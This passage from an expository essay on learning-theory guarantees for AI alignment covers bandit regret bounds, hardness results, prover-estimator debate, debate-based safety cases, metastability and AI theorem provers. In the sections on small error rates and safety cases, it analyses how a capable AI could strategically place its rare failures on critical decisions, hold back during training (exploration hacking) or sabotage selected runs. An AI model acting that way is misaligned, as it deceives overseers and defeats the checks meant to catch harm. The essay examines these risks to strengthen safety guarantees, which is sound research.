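| Blocks that end early | √T | 13 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |

The numbers in the lower rows are therefore large because the proofs are general, not because this problem is difficult. The proof for fixed blocks divides a run of a million rounds into 100 blocks and allows for poor performance in 92 of them. The algorithm with the better rate has the larger bound until about round 1.5 trillion.

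Kosoy and Pathak state that they proved most of the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results themselves, with some help from GPT models in finding literature. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the rate to √T. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix over many rounds of feedback, while people wrote most of the main text. The exponent in the new rate is the best possible, but at a billion rounds neither algorithm's bound is small enough to guarantee anything, even in the smallest case.

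### Small changes that make the problem hard

Kosoy and Pathak also show that slightly more general problems are NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could be used to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time. No one has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The first change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. A simplex is the natural choice when each outcome is one of several categories, such as "delivered", "late" and "lost". The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Kosoy and Pathak translate any network into a hypothesis for which V* is proportional to the square root of the largest possible number of such links. An efficient method for finding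 the best option, even when the hypothesis is known, could therefore be used to solve the maximum cut problem efficiently.

The same difficulty arises when the outcomes still form a ball but the options form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A cube in 100 dimensions has only 200 faces but about 10³⁰ corners, and the best option may be at any corner. A simplex of options is still manageable, because it has only one more corner than it has dimensions and an existing algorithm can treat the corners as a short list.

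The problem also becomes NP-hard if both shapes remain balls but the coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the option. Kosoy and Pathak call these constraints trilinear. Problems with these constraints still belong to the class for which Kosoy proved a √T rate in 2024, so that rate holds for some problems that probably have no efficient learner.

In all these cases, finding the best option is hard even for someone who knows the hypothesis. Learning can also be hard when finding the best option for a known hypothesis is easy. In another construction by Kosoy and Pathak, the hypothesis is a hidden group of k people, and the best option is to name that group. In every round, the adversary shows the learner the same network of acquaintances, and the reward is the share of pairs in the named group who know each other. If the network contains k people who all know each other, they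 might be the hidden group, so a learner with low enough regret must soon name such a group. Finding one is NP-hard, and with 100 people and k = 10 there are about 17 trillion possible groups.

Unlike the agent in the password game, which lacked information, this learner has all the information it will ever get once the first round is over, and lacks only the computing power to use it. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* proves a similar result for ordinary bandits by constructing a class of reward functions for which two queries are enough to identify the best action, but finding that action is computationally hard.

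### The distance from an AI system

The efficient result doesn't cover even the traffic lights, because light durations and trip numbers range over boxes rather than balls, and waiting time isn't a linear function of the durations. It is much further from covering an AI model that chooses words or computer commands, since nobody has shown that linear equations of this kind describe the consequences of the model's choices.

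A bandit also offers the same options on every round, whereas an AI agent that deletes a database or signs a contract changes what it can do next, sometimes permanently. The adversary in a bandit may respond to earlier choices, but only within fixed limits, so the learner can't fall into a trap. The learner can also calculate its reward from what it observes, but for an AI system that is supposed to do what people want, working out how good an outcome is may be much of the problem.

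Appel and Kosoy's results cover tasks with states, but these tasks restart, and each restart undoes whatever the learner did before. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether the techniques behind the efficient bandit learner can be adapted to that setting.

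## Small error rates when the system can choose where it fails

Theorems in learning theory rarely rule out failure entirely. They typically guarantee success with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as one in a million. That may be good enough if the failures are accidents, but a capable system with aims of its own might choose to fail when failure would do the most harm.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its 2025 research agenda around "asymptotic guarantees", which it defines as proofs that a training process will meet some specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team wanted to start with honesty, because many of the ways a misaligned system could cause large-scale harm involve deception.

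The team relies on asymptotic guarantees because experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones, and full formal verification may be too hard. One weakness of this approach is that training may never reach the behaviour the theorem describes. For example, a system might avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it (exploration hacking). Another is that even after successful training, the system still fails in a fraction ε of cases. Learning theory normally treats these failures as random, but the team warns that a sufficiently advanced model "could strategically control the failures".

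### A million decisions a day

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and ε is one in a million, so we expect one failure a day. Suppose 100 of these decisions are critical, meaning a failure on any of them would be a catastrophe. If failures fall at random, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of landing on a critical decision. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 3.6% a year, and the average wait for one is 27 years.

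A system that chooses where to fail can get 999,999 decisions right on the first day and fail on a critical one, and its error rate is still one in a million. The theorem is true of both this system and one that doesn't choose where it fails, and a test that measures only the average error rate can't distinguish them.

If a fraction c of decisions is critical, a system that chooses where it fails can cause catastrophes at up to 1/c times the rate of one that fails at random, provided that c is at least ε. If c is smaller than ε, the guarantee doesn't limit failures on critical decisions. With one critical decision every ten days, the system could fail on every one and stay well within the allowed error rate.

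When a single failure would be catastrophic, the risks of separate decisions add up, as they did for the Bayesian verifier. At this pace, the system makes 3.65 billion decisions in ten years, and an ε of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² would keep the chance of any failure below 1%. This holds even if the system chooses where it fails, because the expected number of failures is at most 0.01 whatever their pattern. But nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. Even if every test succeeded, 95% confidence would take about 1.1 trillion tests, or 3,000 years at a million a day, and the system would have to be unable to tell tests from real use.

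A builder who could recognize the critical decisions in advance could ask for a separate guarantee on them. There would be 365,000 of them in ten years, so an ε of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough. But some critical decisions look routine until they go wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The team's main candidate for a training process with such a guarantee is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking the question into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge one part directly. If honest answers tend to win, training a system to win should also make it honest.

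Barnes (2020), in *Debate update*, reports that in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible values of its smallest factor into ten ranges, and assert that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten assertions is false but can't say which.

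Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover's opening reward is larger the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover breaks the question into q subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false among them.
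3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. If the new probabilities disagree with the earlier one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If they disagree in the other direction, it loses.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to examine next. After d levels of this, human judgement settles the claim that remains.

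The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the example, the estimator can be certain that the number is not prime while giving each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one range contains the smallest factor. The prover doesn't know which range that is, so it can't gain by pointing to any of them.

An honest prover can run into the same difficulty. If a correct argument depends on all ten of its steps, an estimator can reject the conclusion even if it gives each step a 90% chance of being correct. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions remain credible when each step is slightly in doubt.

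### What the debate theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most 1% in the probability of each subclaim can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ%, and in proportion for errors of other sizes. An argument that needs all five of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 5. If a majority of the five is enough and all five are true, ρ is 5/3, because three of them must be wrong to overturn the conclusion.

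Stability protects the honest prover. An estimator that gives a false opening probability must either contradict itself in the next round or misjudge some subclaim by at least 1/ρ times the original error. In each round, the prover picks the subclaim with the largest error to debate next. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so the estimator eventually loses more than it gained from the false opening probability.

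To handle a dishonest prover, the proof constructs an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average. The construction starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. It corrects these estimates whenever a test based on the prover's abilities could distinguish them from the truth, and only a limited number of corrections can be necessary. Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers, which are unknown. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but does not show whether training would find it.

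The main result concerns an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then plays its best reply. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, provided that:

- neither side could gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing its strategy
- the prover can answer every subclaim, except on a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions
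- its arguments are ρ-stable, with the same allowance for exceptions.

For a question of n bits, the estimator needs a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² × ρ^(2d+2) / ε²) that can query the prover at every step. This bound is explicit up to a constant factor.

With five subclaims per round, ten levels and a ρ of 5/3, ρ^(d+1) is about 276. For an error rate of 1%, the prover's knowledge and the stability of its arguments may each fail on at most seven questions in a million. For an error rate of one in a million, each may fail on fewer than one in a billion. Each assumption's failure rate must be about 1,400 times lower than the error rate, so a builder who can't measure stability that precisely can't use the theorem to certify it.

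The proof also gives an upper bound on the number of corrections. For a 1% error rate, the bound is between two and three quadrillion per round, and for an error rate of one in a million it is a hundred million times larger. A much smaller estimator might do as well. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. A full argument of this size has almost ten million endpoints. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, which is about 165 here, whereas a simpler form of recursive debate would need on the order of ten million.

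The theorem's original version defined stability in a way that made the main proof fail. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as co-authors for the corrected version of July 2026. The corrected result is still about an average over questions, so it doesn't rule out the remaining errors falling on the critical ones.

### From the theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The case rests on four claims:

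- Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate below ε.
- At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorem mainly concerns the claim about mistakes. It would show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an infeasible process in which human judges examine every branch of every argument. It would not show that this process leads to the truth, which depends partly on the judges. Random mistakes by judges should average out, but a system could steer debates towards questions that people reliably get wrong. One proposal is to assume that judges are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions, and to report uncertainty whenever an adversary could reverse the answer by choosing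 which questions those are.

A proof can also show that efficient players exist, but showing that training has found them requires separate evidence. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't currently know how to rule out exploration hacking. As one check, they suggest keeping the prover fixed and training the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is evidence the prover wasn't holding back during training.

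The first attempt to train the full protocol did not get far enough to test the theorem, and mostly shows that small models can't yet play the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to debate questions about long texts. The one-billion-parameter prover barely changed during training, and its estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Larger models did not clearly improve either. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how such models learn. They may be right, but the debates were shallow, the subclaims often had little to do with the question, and the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments.

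It is also unclear how many real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) point out in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a majority-vote construction dating back to John von Neumann gives stable arguments when enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. Barnes replied that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. The protocol guards against misleading arguments by rejecting unstable ones, including correct arguments such as a long proof in which every step matters.

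### Living with the remaining failures

A company can limit the harm from rare failures by never acting on a single output. If it averages a thousand forecasts between 0 and 1, one dishonest forecast moves the average by at most 0.001, but it can't average a thousand computer programs. For research papers, Buhl and colleagues suggest training a checker and accepting a paper only if it passes n separate debates. If each debate independently misses a false paper 10% of the time, three debates reduce the chance of accepting it to 0.1%. But a system that chooses its failures would look for flaws that the checker always misses, and if one false paper in ten contains such a flaw, the chance of accepting a false paper is still 10% after three hundred debates.

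Another idea, which UK AISI calls unexploitable search, is to make the system choose at random among acceptable solutions, so that it can't pick the one with a hidden weakness. Stating precisely what this requires is still an open problem.

Continued training addresses a different risk, that behaviour changes once the system is in use. Let D be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on total loss of

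O(D × k × √T + D × ε′ × T)

where ε′ is the error rate that training achieved. Per decision, the first term shrinks over time, but the second doesn't. If D is $1,000 and ε′ is one in a million, a system that makes a million decisions a day can go on losing about $1,000 a day, apart from the hidden constant. Regret therefore isn't sublinear. If D is the value of everything people care about, the bound is vacuous. An update also comes after the damage, and it corrects only the failures that debate detects.

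Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their case to low-stakes settings, where causing an unacceptable outcome would take at least Z bad actions. They assume the worst about each error and propose to calculate how many the agent can make in one run. This calculation also depends on whether failures are random. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of one in a thousand, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, the agent makes 10 per run on average, and the chance of it reaching 50 is below 10⁻¹⁸. But an agent with the same average could make no errors in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. Resetting the data centre doesn't prevent this, because an agent that can recognise when to act from some feature of the task needs no memory of earlier runs. To rule out this pattern, the guarantee would have to limit errors within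 each run.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems could do useful alignment research under that condition, and that the same methods could be extended, for example by using debate to screen many candidate actions before the system takes one. They also think that a proved low error rate would in practice be some evidence that a system isn't badly misaligned. This seems a reasonable judgement about likely systems, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

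### Criticism from safety engineering

Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and some of them think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize alignment safety cases in general for concentrating on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, rather than because it passed test flights. They want developers to list hazards from the start, reduce each one, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

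The complaint about finished systems applies less to the debate case than to most, because its main evidence is about how the system is trained. The point about remaining risk applies more directly. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, but ε is only a probability. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. British regulation requires risks in hard cases to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Applying that rule to a debate-trained system would require actual values for ε and Z, and someone with the authority to accept them.

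Several members of the UK AISI team have since left to found Resolution, a nonprofit. They announced it in June 2026 with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of neural network training. Resolution still aims for asymptotic guarantees, which it now describes as assurance that a training method converges to "a tolerably low chance of unsafe behavior" given enough time and data. It plans to prove them under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, even if they never strictly hold.

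Irving, who leads Resolution's research, told the 80,000 Hours podcast the same month that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods in which AI systems help to supervise themselves would work at scale. The corrected debate theorem, which followed in July, proves something of this kind, but only for provers with stable arguments. The theorem can be a good reason to prefer one training method to another even if real training meets its assumptions only approximately, but it doesn't supply a value of ε for the trained system.

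## What a finite bound costs, and when no rate exists

Adding a finite bound to a true conjecture can make it false. Even when the bounded version is true, it may hold only for a class of environments too narrow to be realistic, or depend on quantities nobody can measure. Its proof may also be longer and explain less.

### A sequence with no computable rate

In 1949 the logician Ernst Specker constructed a sequence that converges although no program can calculate how fast. In one version, a computer works through a numbered list of all programs, running them side by side one step at a time and adding new ones as it goes. When program i halts, the computer adds 2^(−i) to a running total. Let xₙ be the total after n steps, which anyone can calculate by running the computer that long. The total never decreases, and it can't exceed ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, so it converges.

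Suppose a program f could take any error ε and return a step after which the total rises by less than ε. To find out whether program 20 ever halts, we could calculate f(2⁻²⁰) and run the computer up to that step. If program 20 hadn't halted by then, it never would, because halting later would raise the total by 2⁻²⁰. The same method would work for every program, so f would let us solve the halting problem, and since that is impossible, f doesn't exist.

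This is worse than Tao's example of a sequence that jumps at an unknown time, where we didn't know the deadline because we didn't know the sequence. Here we have a single sequence and know exactly how to calculate it. A correct deadline exists for each ε, but no program returns a correct one for every ε.

A sequence can lack a computable rate of convergence even when its limit is known. *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities* (2022) notes that a computable sequence can converge to 0 without a computable rate. The amounts that the computer adds at each step, most of them zero, form such a sequence, because a computable rate for them would also solve the halting problem. If these amounts were an AI system's errors, the theorem "the errors tend to zero" would be true, but any version that gave a computable rate would be false.

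A theorem's conclusion can also lack a rate because its assumptions lack one, as *A note on the finitization of Abelian and Tauberian theorems* (2019) shows for some classical theorems about infinite sums. So if an alignment theorem assumes only that training converges, it may be impossible to derive a rate for its conclusion.

### Learners that have to be programs

*Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) describes a program that can learn any yes-or-no classification a computer can carry out. It tests candidate programs in parallel on labelled examples and stops when one has passed enough tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate has an error rate below ε.

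But there is no bound on the number of examples, even one that may depend on the correct classification. Let δ and ε both be 1%. For any such learner, there is a classification such that, for any number of examples, some source of data makes the learner ask for more with a probability of about 96%. This is because of the halting problem. A correct candidate early in the list may be very slow, and the learner can't tell whether it will ever finish. The learner therefore has to move on to later candidates, which must pass more tests because a longer list gives more chances for a lucky pass. If the learner could find out which programs halt, 3,274 examples would be enough whenever the correct program was among the first million.

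Soloveichik's learner detects when it has finished. A builder can't tell in advance when that will be, but once the learner stops, the builder has an explicit bound on its error, which many limit theorems never provide.

When no rate exists, a small change to the conjecture sometimes yields one. *Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) constructs a class of classifiers that programs can learn, but no computable function bounds the number of examples they need. This holds for learners that must pick their answer from the class. If the learner may answer with a classifier from outside the class, a polynomial number of examples is enough.

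### Probabilities that respect proof

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel's *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (June 2026) proves a limit on ideal reasoning about mathematics. No program can calculate a function that gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and whose probabilities add up correctly for sentences that provably exclude each other.

If a program could confirm that a sentence has positive probability whenever it does, we could go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation. We would choose whichever the program first confirmed to have positive probability together with everything accepted so far. At least one of the two always does, so the program would eventually confirm one. This mechanical procedure would consistently answer every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

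The best remaining option is a limit-computable function, which a program can only approach through successive guesses. The final prices of a logical inductor are an example. Mercier and colleagues argue that such a function is useless to finite reasoners because no one knows at any stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They don't reject limits in general. Statisticians rely on theorems about very large samples, but those theorems come with rates, and sensible scientists check that the rates are reasonable.

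This is a good argument against acting on the limiting probabilities as if we had them. It is weaker against logical induction as a whole, because a program can calculate each day's prices, and those prices have to respect every proof only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues suggest their own relaxation, under which a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" must be sure of B but need not know every theorem.

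### Metastability

When no rate exists, a theorist can still ask for a stretch of chosen length on which the sequence is nearly constant. Tao's finite convergence principle guarantees such a stretch, and mathematicians now call this property metastability.

Any sequence that stays between 0 and 1 and never decreases has a stretch of 100 steps, starting at term 900 or earlier, on which it rises by at most 0.1. To see why, divide the first 1,000 steps into ten stretches of 100. If the sequence rose by more than 0.1 on each of them, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. The bound of 900 is the best possible, because a sequence that jumps by 0.11 at terms 100, 200 and so on up to 900 has no such stretch starting before term 900.

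The required length can also depend on where the stretch starts. Let g(n) be the length required of a stretch that starts at term n, and let h(n) = n + g(n), which is where that stretch ends. Neri and Powell (2024), in *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, give a general bound, which for sequences between 0 and 1 comes to

N = h(h(…h(0)…)), with h applied 1/ε times, rounded up

For a constant length of 100 and an error of 0.1, N is 1,000. If each stretch must last as long as the time already elapsed, we can start at term 1 and put ten checkpoints at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. If the length g(n) is 2ⁿ, the first five checkpoints are 1, 3, 11, 2,059 and a number with 620 digits, and an error of 0.1 requires five more. Such enormous bounds are sometimes unavoidable. Timothy Gowers proved that they are necessary for Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a standard theorem about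 large networks that Tao's essay mentions.

Specker's sequence satisfies all these bounds. It has a quiet stretch of 100 steps within its first 1,000, although nobody can calculate when it will be quiet forever. If a sequence is metastable for every choice of g, it converges. If it didn't, then for some ε, a change of at least ε would follow every starting point, and we could choose g to make every stretch long enough to include one. But if we only know that a sequence is metastable for a single g, it may start moving again as soon as the quiet stretch ends.

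A bound on the number of fluctuations is stronger than metastability but weaker than a rate. Specker's sequence, for example, can rise by 0.1 or more at most ten times. *Oscillation and the mean ergodic theorem for uniformly convex Banach spaces* (2012) uses such sequences to show that a computable bound on that number doesn't imply a computable rate. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a theorem that its behaviour changes substantially at most ten times, with no indication of when.

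Some logicians think metastability is too weak. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) says that metastability "contains almost no constructive content". It shows that deriving convergence from metastability requires a principle equivalent to deciding, for any infinite string of zeros and ones, whether it contains a 1, which no finite search can do in general.

### Extracting bounds from proofs

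The usual proof that a bounded increasing sequence converges gives no numerical bound. In that proof, a sequence between 0 and 1 that never settled would rise by 0.1 again and again, and eventually pass 1. Ten rises are enough to reach 1, and counting them gives the metastable bound. Proof mining systematically recovers such bounds from proofs that don't state them.

Georg Kreisel began this work in the 1950s, and Ulrich Kohlenbach developed it from the 1990s. *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II* (2026) points out that logicians were calculating metastable bounds before Tao named them. Kreisel's version can be pictured as an argument with a sceptic who claims that the sequence never settles and names, for every n, a stretch after n on which it changes. The bound limits how far we have to search to find a named stretch on which the sequence does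 not change.

Proof mining has hundreds of applications, but researchers have only recently extended it systematically to probability. In *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory*, Neri, Oliva and Pischke (2026) prove that computable bounds can be extracted from large classes of proofs about random processes, including proofs that give no method of calculation. The bounds don't depend on the details of the underlying probabilities.

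One application is to supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never above the present one, such as the wealth of someone playing unfavourable games. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that never goes below zero converges with probability 1. There can be no general rate, because wealth that stays at $1 for a trillion rounds and then drops to zero is also such a supermartingale. But *A quantitative Robbins-Siegmund theorem* (Neri and Powell, 2024) gives a metastable bound with a constant of at most 200. For a gambler who starts with $1, whatever the games are, the bound implies that the first 200 million rounds include a stretch of 100 on which, with a probability of at least 90%, the gambler's wealth varies by less than ten cents.

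The Robbins–Siegmund theorem extends Doob's result to quantities that may also drift upwards a little, and it underlies many proofs that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, converges. The general theorem has no rate either, because Doob's theorem is a special case of it. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) derives a quantitative version under assumptions closer to those used in practice. Neri and Powell keep the general theorem and use their metastable version to bound the number of steps that an abstract algorithm needs to find an approximate solution.

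### Could alignment theorems use metastable bounds?

Nobody appears to have published a metastable bound for an alignment theorem, so any such use is an inference from the results above. Logical induction is a natural candidate because the proof that its prices converge uses a trader that buys low and sells high, and so resembles Doob's. If that trader is the hundredth on the algorithm's list and has a budget of $1, its gains can't exceed about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If it earns ten cents each time the price of some sentence goes from below 45 cents to above 55, the price can make at most about 7.6 × 10³¹ such swings. So some stretch of 100 days within the first 10³⁴ days should contain no such swing.

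This would be a finite bound for a theorem that has no computable rate, but it would apply only to the algorithm, since the criterion doesn't constrain any finite period. The bound also covers only the price's stability, not its accuracy. The price might stay at 50 cents for the whole stable period even though arithmetic proves the sentence a week later. Similarly, an AI system could behave badly for 100 days straight, or behave well for 100 days and change on the next.

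Metastability seems more promising where people can stop the process. A theorem like Neri and Powell's step bound might show that some version of a system will meet a specification within a known amount of training. If the builders could recognize that version, they could stop training and use it. The theorem would be much less useful for a system that continues to learn after deployment.

### Narrower classes and unmeasurable quantities

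Another way to get a bound is to consider fewer environments. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, when the constants may depend on the source of data, the error for every nontrivial class of classifiers falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly, where n is the number of examples. The class of essentially all classifiers is in the slow group. For any learner, there is a source on which the error exceeds 1/log₁₀(log₁₀n) for infinitely many n, and that rate is still one half at n = 10¹⁰⁰. Getting a faster guaranteed rate therefore requires excluding some classifiers.

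For agents, *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) describes an algorithm for any finite list of N environments. With high probability, it does nearly as well as possible from its current position on all but O(N log²N) turns. Ignoring the constant, a list of a thousand environments allows about 100,000 poor turns, but the real world is unlikely to be on such a list. A list of 2¹⁰⁰ environments might be more realistic, but it allows around 10³⁴ poor turns. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the paper also proves a matching lower bound. Requiring the algorithm to be computationally efficient can narrow the class further, as with the robust bandits that become NP-hard when a simplex replaces a ball of outcomes.

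A bound may also contain a quantity that nobody knows. Some bounds for learning in environments with finitely many states replace the diameter D with a smaller number H, the bias span, which measures how much total reward an agent following the best policy loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) shows that estimating H can take arbitrarily many samples, even with three states and two actions. In its example, H is 0.5 when a certain reward R is below 0.5. If R is slightly above 0.5, a different policy becomes best and H jumps to (1 + p)R/p, where p is the chance of making a difficult move. With p = 0.001, H goes from 0.5 to about 500. To find a good upper bound on H, a learner has to determine whether R is above or below 0.5, and this takes more samples the closer R is to 0.5.

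An algorithm can sometimes achieve a bound that contains H without taking H as an input. Its users still don't know the bound's value, though, and the algorithm may need many more steps before the bound applies. According to *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025), one such method appears to need on the order of S⁴⁰ × A²⁰ × H¹⁰ steps before its optimal regret bound applies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 100 states, ten actions and an H of 10, that is 10¹¹⁰ steps, compared with the 3.4 × 10¹¹ after which the UCRL2 bound becomes informative.

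### Longer proofs

It takes one line to state that the product of two convergent sequences converges. Neri and Powell's finite version for random sequences needs a bound on how often each sequence fluctuates and another on how large each can become, and it divides the permitted error and the chance of failure between them. In a longer argument, these details can obscure the main idea. *Generalized fluctuation bounds for stochastic algorithms in the presence of compactness* (2026) is, by its own description, arguably "one of the most logically intricate case studies" in proof mining.

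Tao's essay gives a more serious example. Some finite statements, such as the Paris–Harrington theorem, have easy proofs that use infinite sets, but a theorist who insisted on finite methods could never prove them. But once someone has a finite version of a lemma, others can reuse its bound in any proof that uses the lemma, as Neri and Powell hope people will do with theirs.

### Asking for numbers too early

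These drawbacks support an argument against demanding finite bounds at the start of a field. Bounds are easiest to prove in small settings that people already understand, so the demand may steer researchers towards those settings and away from the questions that matter. Bousquet and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Some classes have no uniform bound, so they are unlearnable under PAC theory, and a theorist who accepted only uniform bounds would have dismissed them. Yet for these classes a learner exists whose error falls exponentially on every data source the class allows.

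But a theorem without numbers can be much weaker than it appears. The same work shows that, under mild technical conditions, every class of classifiers is learnable in the limit. So a proof that a particular class is learnable in the limit doesn't distinguish an easy problem from one where the error may fall more slowly than any given rate. Researchers could see the difference only after asking how fast the error falls.

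Both points seem right, and they apply to different demands. The exponential rates that PAC theory missed have constants that depend on the source. Requiring explicit numbers would have excluded these rates, but requiring only a rate would not. So it seems reasonable to ask early on whether a rate exists, even when it is too soon to ask for the constants. A proof that no rate exists would also be useful, because theorists would then know to change the assumptions or settle for a weaker guarantee.

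## Stating conjectures for AI provers

Theorists often leave out rates and constants because tracking them is slow and tedious. AI provers can now do much of this work, which weakens one argument for settling for an asymptotic guarantee. But a prover proves only what the conjecture states, so whoever writes the conjecture must state the intended guarantee correctly.

### What provers can do

By late 2026, AI systems had solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time if a suitable force acts on the fluid. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of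 them open problems. The Lean proofs of the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results use statements that contributors had already written for this collection.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind prover on all 353 problems in the collection that come from a catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It solved nine of them, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. In the simplest version, a language model drafts a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. The full version also keeps a pool of partial proofs, which other models rank, and can pass smaller steps to a specialized prover. The simple version later solved the same nine problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

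Several of the nine results are limit theorems. One is about the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colours gives some k evenly spaced numbers the same colour. The prover showed that the gap between W(k) and W(k+1) tends to infinity. The theorem gives no rate of growth because the problem didn't require one.

### A better rate in optimization

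The same prover also improved a rate. The problem involves two players who adjust their choices step by step, one to make a quantity smaller and the other to make it larger. If each simply moves in the direction that helps most, they can circle forever. An "anchored" method also pulls both back towards their starting point:

z_(t+1) = z_t − α_t × G(z_t) + β_t × (z₀ − z_t)

Here z_t is the pair of choices after t steps, α_t and β_t set the step size and the strength of the pull, and G gives the directions of steepest change and is zero at a solution. In 2019 Ernest Ryu and colleagues proved that the squared length of G shrinks like 1/t^q for any q below 1, but nobody knew whether 1/t was possible. Tsoukalas and colleagues left the schedule for α_t and β_t blank in the Lean file so that the prover could search for a schedule and a proof together. It found a schedule that achieves 1/t.

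*An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine's proof rewritten for human readers. The rewritten version justifies two of its inequalities only for large t and refers readers to the Lean proof for the rest.

The theorem has an explicit constant. Let K be an upper bound on how fast G changes, and let R be the distance from the starting point to a solution. With the simplest choice of schedule, the bound on the squared length of G is about 35,000 × K² × R²/t, where t is the number of steps. The squared length of G is at most K² × R² at the starting point, so the bound guarantees no improvement for about the first 35,000 steps.

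Later the same month, Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*, extended the result to problems with constraints and sharpened an estimate. Using the sharper estimate in the last step of the original proof reduces 35,000 to about 13,500. They also point out that other methods achieve 1/t² for the same quantity, which a lower bound shows is the best possible rate. The prover had answered the question about this method, but someone choosing a method would have needed to ask how it compares with others.

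### From an unstated constant to 5.824

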